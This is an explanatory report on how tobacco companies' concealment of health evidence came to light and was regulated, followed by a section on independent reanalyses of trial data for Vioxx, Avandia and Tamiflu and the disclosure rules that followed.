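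In June 1964 the Federal Trade Commission, which polices misleading advertising, decided to require a strong warning on cigarette packets and in advertisements, and suggested saying that smoking "May Cause Death from Cancer and Other Diseases". The National Commission on Marihuana and Drug Abuse's *History of Tobacco Regulation* describes how the industry got the rule postponed and then persuaded Congress to override it. The companies reportedly thought some law was inevitable and accepted a weak label in return for not having to put warnings in their advertisements.

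The U.S. *Federal Cigarette Labeling and Advertising Act* (1965) required cigarette packets to carry the words "Caution: Cigarette Smoking May Be Hazardous to Your Health" from January 1966. It barred state and federal agencies from requiring any other health statement on packets and, until July 1969, from requiring any health statement in advertisements. The Federal Trade Commission later told Congress there was "virtually no evidence" that the label had a significant effect.

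The warning label helped the companies in court. Smokers and their families filed about 800 claims between 1954 and 1994, and the companies paid no damages. At first the companies argued that nobody had proved cigarettes caused the illness. After 1966 they could add that the smoker had seen the warning and kept smoking. *Compromise or Capitulation?*, a 2009 article on tobacco legislation, calls this defence important. The companies also refused to settle and made each case so expensive that many plaintiffs gave up.

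Rose Cipollone, who had smoked since 1942 and had lung cancer, sued three companies in 1983. A federal appeals court held that awarding damages for inadequate warnings would upset the balance Congress had struck between informing the public and protecting the economy. In 1992 the U.S. Supreme Court partly disagreed. It ruled that smokers could not claim that advertisements after 1969 should have carried stronger warnings, but they could claim that the companies had lied or conspired to hide the facts. Cipollone had died by then, and her family dropped the case. Later plaintiffs knew they needed proof of deceit, and the best proof was in the companies' files.

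### Banzhaf's free airtime

John Banzhaf, a young New York lawyer, found a forum that the 1965 law had left open. The Federal Communications Commission's fairness doctrine required broadcasters that aired one side of a controversial public issue to air the other. Banzhaf asked WCBS, a New York television station, for time to answer its cigarette commercials. The station replied that its news programmes had covered the dangers of smoking and that it doubted the doctrine applied to advertising.

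Banzhaf complained to the Commission, which ruled in June 1967 that the doctrine applied. According to the Schaffer Library of Drug Policy, the Commission refused his request for equal time but told the station to give "a significant amount of time" each week, free of charge. A federal appeals court upheld the ruling in 1968, in an opinion by David Bazelon, who later wrote the DDT judgment.

*The Effects of Government Regulation on Teenage Smoking* (Lewit, Coate and Grossman, 1981) reports that the three main networks broadcast 1,300 anti-smoking messages in 1968 and 1,560 in 1970. The 1970 messages would have cost $75 million, about a third of the value of the cigarette commercials. The health charities that made most of the messages could not have paid that much.

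Cigarette consumption per adult fell every year that the anti-smoking messages ran. An article from the Cato Institute puts the decline at 2.6 per cent a year from 1968 to 1970, compared with 1.6 per cent a year from 1964 to 1970. Many states raised cigarette taxes sharply in the late 1960s, which may explain part of the difference, according to a reply from the Cato Institute. *Changes in the Smoking-and-Health Environment*, a chapter of the Surgeon General's 1989 report, reviews studies that tried to separate the causes. Most found that the messages reduced smoking, with estimates ranging from a small effect to 14 per cent of consumption. One found no separate effect and attributed the decline to a delayed response to the 1964 report.

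Lewit and colleagues had better data on teenagers, from a national survey that happened to start before the messages and continue during them. After adjusting for cigarette prices, family income and other differences among 5,308 young people, they found the share who smoked was 3.0 percentage points lower once the messages began. The gap was 5.2 points in the first year and about half that afterwards, so the shock seems to have worn off. The survey covered too few years to rule out the effects of other changes over the same period.

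In 1969 the companies offered to stop advertising on television and radio, and Congress banned the commercials from January 1971. Stations then no longer had to balance the commercials with anti-smoking messages, and the number of these messages fell by almost 80 per cent from its 1969 level. One economist calculated that cigarette advertising had raised annual consumption by 95 cigarettes per person, while the messages had lowered it by 531. If he was right, the ban helped the companies, but other researchers found that it reduced smoking slightly. The same law strengthened the warning on packets but, as the CDC notes, stopped states from restricting cigarette advertising on health grounds.

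### Hirayama and the risk to bystanders

The companies could defend smoking as an adult's free choice as long as it seemed to harm only smokers, but non-smokers who breathed other people's smoke had made no such choice. Non-smokers could also complain to city councils and state legislatures, because federal law blocked them from regulating cigarette labels and advertising but not where people smoked. In 1978 a polling firm warned the Tobacco Institute that concern about non-smokers was the most dangerous development the industry had yet faced.

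Strong evidence of a cancer risk came three years later. Takeshi Hirayama, in *Non-smoking wives of heavy smokers have a higher risk of lung cancer* (1981), used a study that had interviewed at least 91 per cent of the people aged 40 and over in 29 Japanese health districts. The interviewers had questioned husbands and wives separately. This let Hirayama, an epidemiologist at Japan's National Cancer Centre, follow 91,540 non-smoking wives for 14 years and compare them by their husbands' habits:

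| Husband's smoking | Wives | Lung cancer deaths | Deaths per 100,000 a year, adjusted | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None or occasional | 21,895 | 32 | 8.7 | 1.00 |
| Former, or 1–19 a day | 44,184 | 86 | 14.0 | 1.61 |
| 20 or more a day | 25,146 | 56 | 18.1 | 2.08 |

Hirayama checked whether smokers' wives had more lung cancer simply because they led unhealthier lives. Husbands' smoking made no difference to their wives' deaths from stomach cancer, cervical cancer or heart disease, and husbands' drinking had no significant effect on their wives' lung cancer. The link with smoking also appeared in farming families, so city air could not explain it.

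The result was still much easier to challenge than the tenfold difference between smokers and non-smokers, because a far weaker hidden factor could explain it. It also depended a good deal on the adjustment for age and occupation, since the raw counts give ratios of only about 1.3 and 1.5. Some of the wives may have smoked and denied it. Because smokers tend to marry smokers, such women would be more common among smokers' wives, making passive smoking look more dangerous than it is.

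Later research confirmed the risk but found it smaller. *Passive smoking*, a 1986 review, judged the published studies consistent with a 20 to 50 per cent increase in risk. *The accumulated evidence on lung cancer and environmental tobacco smoke* (1997) combined 37 studies covering 4,626 cases and found that living with a smoker raised a non-smoker's risk by 24 per cent. Allowing for misclassified smokers and differences in diet hardly changed the figure.

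The industry hired Nathan Mantel, the statistician whose test Hirayama had used, to write a critique, and built an advertising campaign around it. *Hirayama's work has stood the test of time* (Ong and Glantz) cites an industry estimate that the advertisements reached 80 per cent of Americans. The campaign backfired by drawing other epidemiologists to the question. By 1986 there were 13 studies, and both the Surgeon General and the National Academy of Sciences concluded that other people's smoke causes lung cancer.

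These findings helped campaigners win laws against smoking in workplaces and public places, though several states had already passed such laws in the 1970s, before Hirayama's study. It is unclear whether the early laws reduced smoking. The Surgeon General's 1989 report describes three studies that found less smoking where restrictions were stronger, but none concluded that the restrictions were the cause. Restrictions may instead have been easier to pass in places with fewer smokers.

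### How the documents came out

In April 1994 the heads of seven tobacco companies told a congressional committee under oath that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. Within weeks, Stanton Glantz, a prominent anti-smoking campaigner and professor at the University of California, San Francisco, received about 4,000 pages of the cigarette maker Brown and Williamson's internal papers. The sender used the name "Mr. Butts". Merrell Williams had secretly copied the papers while working as a paralegal for a law firm that represented the company.

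Brown and Williamson went to court to get the papers back from the university and lost. In July 1995 the university put them on the internet, and Glantz's group published five articles about them in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*. Much of the story would have come out without Glantz, because the *New York Times* and members of Congress already had some of the papers. His group added a systematic analysis and an archive that anyone could check.

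Many more documents came out through discovery. Minnesota and a health insurer, Blue Cross and Blue Shield, sued the companies in 1994 to recover the cost of treating smokers. The companies could not defend themselves by arguing that the plaintiffs had chosen to smoke. The plaintiffs obtained about 35 million pages, and the court rejected the companies' claims that many of the most sensitive papers were confidential legal advice. The companies settled in May 1998 for more than $6 billion and agreed to keep the documents open to the public.

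The documents showed that company officials had privately accepted much of what they publicly disputed. In July 1963 Brown and Williamson's chief lawyer wrote, "We are, then, in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug". Six months later the Surgeon General's committee, which had not seen the company's research, called smoking a habit. A 1969 Brown and Williamson memo included the words "Doubt is our product". According to a 1981 memo, the Tobacco Institute had attacked Hirayama's study "knowing that the work was correct".

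The archives also showed that the companies had disguised their role in research. *How the tobacco industry responded to an influential study* (Hong and Bero, 2002) traced a Japanese survey that the companies had commissioned to discredit Hirayama. British American Tobacco's chief scientist secretly supervised it, and a Philip Morris memo discussed ways to "hide" the industry's involvement. The published article named an industry consultant as its only author and disclosed tobacco company funding, but not the companies' part in running the study. Urine tests suggested that 22 of 106 women who said they had never smoked were smokers. Misreporting is a real problem, and the finding may be sound, but readers could not know that the companies had planned the study to reach a result that helped them.

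*The Tobacco Industry's Role in the 16 Cities Study* describes a similar case in the United States. R.J. Reynolds designed a study to oppose a federal rule on smoking at work, and its staff did all the field and laboratory work. The study concluded that people breathed in two to four times as much smoke at home as at work, but the data showed that most of the "smoking workplaces" in the comparison restricted smoking.

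The companies' most useful defence had been that they honestly doubted the science. Epidemiologists could show that this doubt was unreasonable, but proving it insincere required the companies' internal papers. Leaks and legal discovery were therefore decisive, though outside watchdogs had little control over either. Williams took the first papers from his employer's client, and a state government had the legal power and money to make the companies release the rest.

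### The settlement and the racketeering judgment

In November 1998 the four largest tobacco companies settled with 46 states. The other four states, including Minnesota, had already settled separately. The companies agreed to pay about $206 billion over 25 years, stop advertising with billboards and cartoon characters, and close the Tobacco Institute and the industry's research council. They also had to put their documents online.

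Tobacco companies kept many other ways to advertise. *Reported awareness of tobacco advertising and promotion in China*, which compares several countries' rules, reports that American tobacco advertising spending rose by 22.3 per cent in 1999, to $8.24 billion. The states could spend the settlement money as they liked, and most spent little of it on reducing smoking.

The federal government sued the tobacco companies in 1999 under a racketeering law that Congress had written mainly to fight organised crime. In August 2006 Judge Gladys Kessler ruled that the companies had conspired for decades to deceive the public. *Exposure to Court-Ordered Tobacco Industry Antismoking Advertisements Among US Adults* lists the subjects of the deception: the health effects of smoking, addiction, "light" cigarettes, the manipulation of nicotine delivery, and second-hand smoke. An earlier appeal ruling had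 prevented Kessler from taking the companies' past profits, so she ordered them to publish corrections. After years of appeals, the first corrections appeared in newspapers and on television in November 2017.

### What reduced smoking

In 1965, 42.4 per cent of American adults smoked. The share fell to 25.5 per cent in 1990, 20.9 per cent in 2005 and 11.5 per cent in 2021. More than half of this decline came before the Brown and Williamson papers were disclosed, so the documents cannot have caused that part.

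Publicity explains much of the early decline. According to the Surgeon General's 1989 report, major events such as the 1964 report reduced consumption by 3 to 8 per cent in the year they happened, though many researchers thought the effect soon faded. The 1989 report also cites an estimate that the United States had 56 million smokers in 1985 and would have had 91 million without the publicity, taxes and changing social attitudes since 1964. The estimate depends on assumptions about how many people would otherwise have started smoking, especially women, whose smoking had been rising quickly.

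Lewit and colleagues estimated that a 10 per cent rise in cigarette prices would reduce the number of teenage smokers by about 12 per cent, but the number of cigarettes adults buy by only about 4 per cent. The companies raised the price of a packet by 45 cents, or roughly a fifth, when they settled in 1998. Smoking among high-school students fell from 36.4 per cent in 1997 to 21.9 per cent in 2003. By the earlier estimate, the 1998 price rise alone would account for more than half of this fall, although taxes also rose and new anti-smoking campaigns began. The documents may therefore have reduced smoking mainly by forcing a settlement that made cigarettes more expensive.

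### The WHO treaty, the 2009 law and the newest limits

The World Health Organization's members adopted the Framework Convention on Tobacco Control in May 2003. The treaty commits its parties, now more than 180, to large health warnings, protection from second-hand smoke and a comprehensive advertising ban where their constitutions allow one. *The impact of tobacco control policies on smoking initiation* cites a study of 22 wealthy countries in which comprehensive bans strongly reduced consumption and partial ones had little effect. A later study of 52 countries found that both kinds worked. The United States signed the treaty in 2004 but has never ratified it.

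The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tried to regulate cigarettes in 1996, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2000 that it had no authority to do so. Congress gave the FDA that authority in 2009, with the support of Philip Morris, the largest US cigarette company. The FDA can limit the nicotine in cigarettes, but it cannot require companies to remove it completely or ban cigarettes.

Litigation has slowed the FDA. The 2009 law called for picture warnings on cigarette packets, and a court threw out the agency's first set in 2012. In August 2026 another appeals court kept a second set on hold because it found that the agency had probably exceeded its powers by adding two new warnings, according to Law360's *5th Circ. Backs Delay Of FDA's 11-Warning Cigarette Rule*. American packets still carry text warnings from the 1980s.

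The proposed limit on nicotine in cigarettes has made little progress either. The FDA announced the idea in 2018, dropped it in 2019 and revived it in 2022, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigarette Nicotine Cuts Proposed in Last-Minute FDA Rule*. FDA's *Tobacco Product Standard for Nicotine Yield of Cigarettes* (2025), published four days before President Biden left office, would make cigarettes much less addictive. FR Tracker still listed it as a proposal in February 2026. In May, *Big Tobacco comes out on top after FDA shake-up* (Abutaleb, Rumney and Prentice, 2026) reported that the agency had loosened its regulation of new vapes and nicotine pouches.

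Britain has gone further. The NHS's *What is the new law on tobacco* explains that from 1 January 2027, British shops may not sell tobacco to anyone born on or after 1 January 2009, even after they turn 18. The Canadian Press' *Behind the push to make smoking and vaping illegal for a generation* (2026) describes a campaign for a similar law in Canada. In France, a National Assembly committee has approved a generational ban as an amendment to the 2027 social security budget, according to Génération sans tabac's *En France, la commission des affaires sociales adopte l'interdiction générationnelle*.

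New Zealand passed a generational ban in 2022, but a new government repealed it in 2024 before it took effect. Bentley (2026), in *A new generation of the same old nicotine policy mistakes*, objects that generational bans take away adults' freedom and ignore the failures of prohibition. The Maldives began enforcing a ban only in November 2025, so there is little evidence yet on whether these bans create a large black market.

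## Independent reanalysis of drug data: Vioxx, Avandia and Tamiflu, 1999 to today

Unlike tobacco companies, which could sell cigarettes without showing anyone their research, a drug company must convince a regulator that its product works and is acceptably safe before selling it. Much of the evidence therefore exists before the first prescription, but for decades hardly anyone outside the company and the regulator could read most of it. In 1999 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the painkiller Vioxx, the diabetes drug Avandia and the flu drug Tamiflu. All three became big sellers, and independent researchers later got enough of the trial data to check the claims about them.

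### What drug trials miss

The company that wants to sell a drug usually designs the trials, pays for them and owns the results. In a randomised trial, researchers randomly assign some patients to the new drug and the rest to an older drug or a placebo (a dummy pill). If the groups are large enough, a later difference between them is probably due to the treatment.

A drug company describes each trial to regulators in a clinical study report. According to Doshi, Jefferson and Del Mar (2012), in *The Imperative to Share Clinical Study Reports*, these reports run to hundreds or thousands of pages and include the trial's protocol, analysis plan and detailed tables. Doctors usually see only a short journal article, if the company publishes one at all. Germany's institute for assessing medical treatments checked both kinds of document for 12 basic items, such as how the trial assigned patients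 and what side effects it recorded. *Access to regulatory data from the European Medicines Agency* reports that the study reports gave complete information on 90 per cent of the items and the journal articles on 46 per cent.

Even an honest and complete trial can miss a serious harm. Suppose that 0.5 per cent of patients have a heart attack each year and that a new drug doubles the risk. A six-month trial with 1,000 patients on the drug and 1,000 on a placebo would average about 5 heart attacks in the drug group and 2.5 in the placebo group, and chance often produces a gap that small. If a million people then take the drug for a year, it will cause 5,000 extra heart attacks. Their doctors are unlikely to notice the increase, because some middle-aged patients have heart attacks anyway.

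One remedy is a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many trials. It compares the drug group with the control group within each trial and averages the comparisons, giving more weight to trials with more information. The result can be badly wrong if companies have published only their favourable trials.

### Vioxx and the naproxen explanation

Older painkillers such as naproxen block two enzymes, COX-1 and COX-2. COX-2 contributes to inflammation, while COX-1 helps protect the stomach lining, which is why the older drugs can cause ulcers. Merck designed Vioxx (rofecoxib) to block only COX-2. But COX-2 also helps make a substance that discourages blood clots, and COX-1 helps make one that promotes them, so blocking only COX-2 might cause heart attacks.

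In Merck's VIGOR trial, 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis took either Vioxx or naproxen. The *New England Journal of Medicine* published the results in November 2000. Vioxx was easier on the stomach, but more of the people taking it had heart attacks. The article gave only percentages and presented the difference as a lower risk with naproxen. Five years later the journal's editors, Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen (2005), in *Expression of Concern*, printed the actual numbers:

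| Heart attacks in VIGOR | Vioxx | Naproxen | Relative risk (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counted in the article | 17 | 4 | 4.25 (1.39–17.37) |
| Including three the article left out | 20 | 4 | 5.00 (1.68–20.13) |

The editors had learned of the three missing heart attacks in 2001, when the FDA released updated data, but assumed the attacks had happened too late to be included in the article. Lawyers suing Merck then obtained by subpoena a July 2000 memo showing that at least two of the article's authors had known about all three heart attacks four and a half months before publication. The omission also made Vioxx look safer for most patients. The article had suggested that the danger was mainly to people whose history of heart disease or stroke called for aspirin, but all three heart attacks were in people without such a history.

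Merck said that naproxen had prevented heart attacks and that Vioxx had not caused any. This was plausible because naproxen, like aspirin, makes blood less likely to clot. VIGOR had no placebo group, so it could not show whether naproxen had lowered the risk of heart attacks or Vioxx had raised it.

### The 2001 reanalysis

Three Cleveland Clinic cardiologists, Mukherjee, Nissen and Topol (2001), tested Merck's explanation in *Risk of Cardiovascular Events Associated With Selective COX-2 Inhibitors*, using data that Merck had submitted to the FDA and the agency had put online. Forty-five of the 4,047 patients on Vioxx suffered a heart attack, a stroke or another serious clotting problem, compared with 20 of the 4,029 on naproxen. The relative risk was 2.38, with a confidence interval from 1.39 to 4.00.

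The three cardiologists then compared VIGOR with the placebo groups of four earlier aspirin trials. The 23,407 people on placebo had heart attacks at a rate of 0.52 per cent a year, against 0.74 per cent for those on Vioxx in VIGOR, so Vioxx appeared to raise the risk. They acknowledged that this was weak evidence, because VIGOR's patients had rheumatoid arthritis, which itself raises the risk of a heart attack. The same comparison made a rival drug, Celebrex, look equally dangerous, although its own large trial had found no significant difference between it and two older painkillers. The cardiologists asked for a new trial designed to measure the risk to the heart, and called it "mandatory" because so many people were taking the drugs.

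A stronger argument against Merck's explanation was that, if Vioxx had no effect on the heart, naproxen must have prevented four out of every five heart attacks to produce a ratio of 20 to 4. *Risk of cardiovascular events and rofecoxib*, a meta-analysis published in *The Lancet* in late 2004, combined observational studies of naproxen and found that it reduced heart attacks by about 14 per cent. That would produce a relative risk of 1 ÷ 0.86, or about 1.16, well below the bottom of VIGOR's interval. The same analysis pooled the randomised trials of Vioxx in the order in which their results had accumulated. By the end of 2000 they already showed a relative risk of 2.30, based on 52 heart attacks. The paper concluded, with the benefit of hindsight, that Vioxx should have come off the market years earlier.

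### Who got Vioxx withdrawn?

David Graham, a drug safety officer at the FDA, studied the medical records of 1.4 million members of Kaiser Permanente, a large Californian health plan. In August 2004 he reported that high doses of Vioxx carried more than three times the heart risk of Celebrex. That November he told a Senate committee that his managers had pressed him to soften his conclusions. He also estimated that Vioxx had caused between 88,000 and 139,000 heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths in the United States. He multiplied risks from trials by the number of people taking the drug, so the estimate is reliable only if ordinary patients resembled the people in the trials. Because Graham worked for the regulator, he was a whistleblower rather than an outside watchdog.

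By the time he testified, Vioxx was already off the market. Merck had been testing, in a trial called APPROVe, whether the drug stopped growths in the colon from coming back. *Failing the Public Health* (Topol, 2004) reports that 3.5 per cent of the patients on Vioxx had a heart attack or stroke, compared with 1.9 per cent on placebo. Because the trial compared Vioxx with a placebo, naproxen could not explain the difference. Merck stopped the trial and withdrew the drug on 30 September 2004. Topol, who had co-written the 2001 reanalysis, complained that the harm had come to light "only by happenstance", in a trial meant for something else.

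Merck's own trial therefore ended the sale of Vioxx, and would probably have done so on the same day even if the Cleveland cardiologists had published nothing. They had identified the danger three years earlier and asked for the right experiment, but no one had to run it. The FDA generally could not order a safety trial of a drug already on sale until Congress gave it that power in 2007. The agency added VIGOR's heart findings to the label in April 2002, but Merck had already given it those findings.

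### Avandia: a meta-analysis from a company's website

GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) got Avandia (rosiglitazone) approved by showing that it lowered blood sugar in people with type 2 diabetes. About two-thirds of people with diabetes die of heart and circulatory disease, but the early trials were too small to show what Avandia did to the heart. European regulators rejected the drug in 1999, then approved it in 2000 and asked GSK for a long heart-safety trial, which became known as RECORD.

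The data for an independent check of Avandia came from a lawsuit over another GSK drug. In 2004 New York's attorney general sued GSK, alleging that it had concealed unfavourable trials of its antidepressant Paxil in children. To settle the case, GSK agreed to put the results of its trials online. Steven Nissen, who had co-written the Vioxx reanalysis, and the statistician Kathy Wolski searched the new website for trials of Avandia. They added trials from the FDA's files and two large published trials.

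Nissen and Wolski (2007), in *Effect of Rosiglitazone on the Risk of Myocardial Infarction*, screened 116 trials and found 48 that had a randomised comparison group and lasted more than 24 weeks. They dropped six in which nobody had a heart attack or died of heart or circulatory disease. Of the remaining 42, 26 were unpublished trials from GSK's website. Together they gave these results:

| | Avandia (15,560 patients) | Other treatment or placebo (12,283 patients) | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
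|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attacks | 86 | 72 | 1.43 (1.03–1.98) |
| Deaths from heart or circulatory disease | 39 | 22 | 1.64 (0.98–2.74) |

The odds ratio shows a 43 per cent higher risk of heart attack on Avandia, even though 0.55 per cent of all the patients on the drug had a heart attack, compared with 0.59 per cent of the others. The figures differ because the trials divided their patients differently. Most trials were short, so few people had time to have a heart attack, and they put many more patients on Avandia than on the alternative. One of the large trials ran for several years and had twice as many patients on other drugs as on Avandia. Adding all the patients together therefore compares many Avandia patients in short trials with many other patients in a long one.

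Nissen and Wolski avoided this by comparing patients within each trial. If a trial gave Avandia to 200 people and another drug to 100, and three of the 300 had heart attacks, two of the three should have been on Avandia if the drugs were equally safe. If all three were, the excess is one. Their method, named after the statistician Richard Peto, adds up these excesses and divides the total by the sum of their variances to get the logarithm of the odds ratio.

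The published confidence interval implies an excess of only about 13 heart attacks, with 86 occurring on Avandia when about 73 would have been expected. If doctors had reclassified about three of the 86 as something else, the result would no longer have been statistically significant. This was a real possibility, because the trials had not set out to study heart attacks, and most had no independent panel to check the diagnoses. Nissen and Wolski warned that small changes in classification could affect their odds ratios, and asked GSK to give outside academics individual patients' records.

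### The statistical dispute

Critics first objected to leaving out trials in which no one had a heart attack. Such trials give no direct information about which drug is worse, but they show that heart attacks were rare on both, so leaving them out can make a danger look larger in absolute terms. To include them, statisticians usually add a small number, such as half a heart attack, to each group, and the result depends partly on the number they choose. Friedrich, Beyene and Adhikari (2009), in *Rosiglitazone*, pointed out that such choices can change the result substantially when events are few. *Thiazolidinediones and Cardiovascular Risk*, a review of this class of drugs, reports that the increase in heart attacks was not statistically significant under some other methods, though every meta-analysis it covered still leaned towards harm.

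Patients who left the trials early also made the results harder to interpret. *Bayesian Random‐Effects Meta‐Analysis of Aggregate Data on Clinical Events* describes a later set of 54 Avandia trials that the FDA received in 2010. In two-thirds of them, the dropout rate was higher in the comparison group than in the Avandia group. If researchers stopped counting heart attacks when a patient left, they would have tracked Avandia patients for longer and recorded more of their heart attacks. This would make the drug look more dangerous than it was.

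### Restrictions, and their reversal

The FDA issued a safety alert soon after the article came out on 21 May 2007. By 6 June its commissioner was promising Congress stronger warnings on Avandia's label, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2007). In July an FDA advisory panel voted 20 to 3 that the drug increased the risk of heart trouble, but 22 to 1 to keep it on the market.

GSK answered with RECORD, a trial that compared Avandia with standard drugs in 4,447 patients over an average of five and a half years. According to *Cardiovascular safety of non-insulin pharmacotherapy for type 2 diabetes*, patients on Avandia were about as likely as the others to go to hospital or die because of heart or circulatory disease. The hazard ratio, which compares the rates in the two groups over time, was 0.99, with a confidence interval from 0.85 to 1.16. For heart attacks alone it was 1.14, but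 the interval ran from 0.80 to 1.63. RECORD's results were therefore consistent both with no added risk of heart attack and with the 43 per cent increase that Nissen and Wolski had found.

Many researchers distrusted RECORD, partly because patients and doctors knew which drug each patient was taking. In 2010 the European Medicines Agency (EMA) suspended Avandia. The FDA limited it to patients in a special programme, who had to get it from approved mail-order pharmacies.

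The FDA then asked for an independent review of RECORD. *Rosiglitazone use and associated adverse event rates in Canada* recounts that researchers at Duke University re-examined the trial's records and confirmed its original findings. Their review helped lead the FDA to lift its main restrictions on Avandia in 2013. An earlier independent check of trial data had helped bring about those restrictions.

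Outsiders eventually got much of the patient data that Nissen and Wolski had asked for. In *Updating insights into rosiglitazone and cardiovascular risk through shared data*, Wallach, Wang and colleagues (2020) obtained individual records for 21,156 patients in 33 trials through a website that GSK set up for researchers. They estimated an odds ratio for heart attack of 1.17 (confidence interval 0.92 to 1.51). The estimate fell to 1.09 when they added trials for which they had only summaries. The evidence of harm was clearest for heart failure, in which the heart pumps too weakly, with an odds ratio of 1.54 (1.14 to 2.09).

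They also compared the patient records with the summaries that earlier researchers had used, and found more heart attacks in the records for 26 of 29 trials. Nissen and Wolski had therefore worked from incomplete counts, as they had feared, but the fuller counts did not strengthen their case.

The 43 per cent figure was probably too high. Avandia may raise the risk of a heart attack slightly or not at all. Later evidence has not ruled out an increase, so the 2007 article was not simply a false alarm. The drug does cause heart failure, but regulators had warned about that before 2007. The FDA was reasonable both to act in 2007 and to ease its restrictions in 2013.

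The article's influence is much clearer than its accuracy. After it appeared, American doctors quickly stopped prescribing Avandia, whose annual sales had peaked at about $3.3 billion in 2006. GSK had done a similar pooled analysis and given it to the FDA in 2006, so the outsiders were not the first to see the signal, but neither GSK nor the FDA had told patients and doctors about it.

The dispute also led the FDA to require makers of new diabetes drugs to test whether the drugs raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. These trials were expensive, and companies ran them only to rule out harm. In 2015, one of them unexpectedly showed that a new class of diabetes drugs helped prevent heart failure, according to AJMC, a managed care journal.

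### A question about Tamiflu

Governments stockpiled Tamiflu (oseltamivir) in case of a flu pandemic, and the United States had nearly $1.5 billion worth by 2009. Health officials in several countries expected the drug to prevent complications such as pneumonia, and the US health department said it would keep people out of hospital. Doshi and colleagues trace most of these claims to one 2003 meta-analysis of ten trials run by the manufacturer, Roche.

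The FDA had seen the same trials and disagreed. It required the label to state that Tamiflu had not been shown to reduce complications, and cited Roche for claiming otherwise. But it never challenged the other US agencies that made the same claim.

Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence and limits industry funding of its reviews, had also accepted the 2003 analysis. In July 2009 the Japanese paediatrician Keiji Hayashi wrote to ask why. His message, which *Complications* (Cohen 2009) reprints, pointed out that four of the analysis's six authors worked for Roche and a fifth was its paid consultant. Only two of the ten trials had appeared in full in medical journals. In those two, the odds of a chest complication were 1.8 times as high on placebo as on Tamiflu, a difference that was not statistically significant. In the other eight, they were about 4.4 times as high.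 Nearly all the evidence for the benefit therefore came from trials that nobody outside the company could check.

The Cochrane reviewers could not answer him, so they asked Roche for the data. Roche offered access under a confidentiality agreement that required them to keep the agreement itself secret, and they refused to sign. In December 2009 they withdrew their earlier conclusion that Tamiflu prevents complications. The *BMJ*, a British medical journal, published their new review alongside an investigation with Channel 4 News.

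### Four years of asking

Roche promised that month to release "full study reports" for the ten trials within days. It provided about 3,200 pages, which turned out to be only parts of the reports. Over the next year and a half, it gave several reasons for not sending the rest. Roche said that it had already released more than outsiders usually get without a confidentiality agreement, that the reviewers had what they needed, that some of them had shown they were not independent, and that checking drugs in detail was a job for regulators.

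Doshi and colleagues were a party to this dispute, but they print Roche's replies with dates, so their account is easy to check. They thought some concerns, such as patients' privacy, were legitimate, but said Roche never explained why it could not remove the patients' names. Roche's argument about regulators was weaker than it sounded, since the EMA did not have the full reports for at least 15 Tamiflu trials, apparently because it had never asked for them.

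The reviewers got tens of thousands of pages from the EMA in 2011 through a freedom of information request. They also counted the trials, which they had not been able to do from any public list. By 2012 they knew of at least 123, and 60 per cent of the patient data from Roche's large treatment trials remained unpublished, according to Infection Control Today. That year the *BMJ*'s editor raised the matter with a Roche board member in an *Open letter to Roche about oseltamivir trial data*. Roche handed over the full reports in 2013. GSK supplied reports on its flu drug, Relenza, which the team was also reviewing.

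Jefferson, Jones and colleagues (2014) drew on 107 clinical study reports in *Neuraminidase inhibitors for preventing and treating influenza in healthy adults and children*. In adults, Tamiflu shortened flu symptoms by 16.8 hours, from 7 days to 6.3. They found no significant effect on hospital admissions. The drug caused vomiting in about one in 22 adults who took it. When taken to prevent flu, it spared about one person in 33 the symptoms.

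The pneumonia result shows why the full reports mattered. Overall, Tamiflu seemed to prevent one case of pneumonia for every 100 people treated. But most of the cases were unconfirmed reports from patients, and no treatment trial reported results based on X-rays. In the five trials that used a more detailed form to record pneumonia, the benefit was not statistically significant. Readers of a journal article that gave only the number of cases could not have known how weak the evidence was.

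### The 2015 analysis

The following year a different team reached a more favourable conclusion from mostly the same trials. *Oseltamivir treatment for influenza in adults* (2015), by Joanna Dobson and three colleagues, used the records of 4,328 individual patients in nine trials. Roche paid for the work through a foundation, and CEBM (2015), an Oxford centre for evidence-based medicine, quotes the team's statement that neither the company nor the foundation had any part in the analysis. The two sets of results for adults compare as follows:

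| | Cochrane review, 2014 | Patient-level analysis, 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Main comparison | Everyone treated for suspected flu | Only people with confirmed flu |
| Symptoms shortened by | 16.8 hours | 25.2 hours |
| Hospital admissions | No significant difference | 0.6% on Tamiflu, 1.7% on placebo |
| Chest complications | One fewer unconfirmed pneumonia per 100 people | Complications needing antibiotics: 4.9% on Tamiflu, 8.7% on placebo |
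| Extra cases of vomiting per 100 people | 4.6 | 4.7 |

The two teams disagreed less than their conclusions suggest, because most of the difference on symptoms came from which patients they counted. When the 2015 team counted everyone in the trials, infected or not, Tamiflu shortened symptoms by 17.8 hours, close to Cochrane's figure.

There is a good case for counting only infected people, since an antiviral drug cannot help someone without the virus, but doctors often prescribe Tamiflu without a test. An NHS commentary notes that uninfected patients got no benefit, so the more of them doctors treat, the worse the balance of benefit and harm becomes.

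Counting only infected people may also undermine the randomisation. The trials identified some infections by a fourfold rise in antibodies in the blood. The Cochrane team found that people on Tamiflu were less likely to show this rise, which suggests that the drug itself may affect the test. If so, the comparison would exclude some infected people on Tamiflu but include similar people on placebo, and the two groups would no longer be alike.

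The claim about hospital admissions has not held up well. A larger meta-analysis of infected outpatients, published in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2023, found no significant reduction. The Cochrane team's 2014 view on complications roughly matched what the FDA had put on the label in 1999. The outsiders contributed by showing other governments that the evidence for their stockpiles was much weaker than they had thought. The reports came too late to affect the 2009 purchases, but in 2017 the World Health Organization downgraded Tamiflu on its list of essential medicines.

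### What companies must now disclose

None of the three teams had a legal right to all the information it needed. The Vioxx team used documents that the FDA had put online for a meeting, Nissen and Wolski benefited from a lawsuit about an antidepressant, and the Cochrane team had to campaign for years for access. New rules have since made some of this information public by default.

The first change was trial registration. From 2005, leading medical journals refused to publish a trial unless its sponsor had entered it in a public register before enrolling patients. Outsiders could then see that a trial existed even if its results never appeared. In September 2007, during the Avandia dispute, Congress passed a law that went further by requiring results to be posted. Companies and researchers must generally post the results of trials covered by the law on ClinicalTrials.gov within a year of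 finishing the main measurements, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig (2026). The disputes over Vioxx and Paxil had already built support for such a law, so Avandia was not the only cause.

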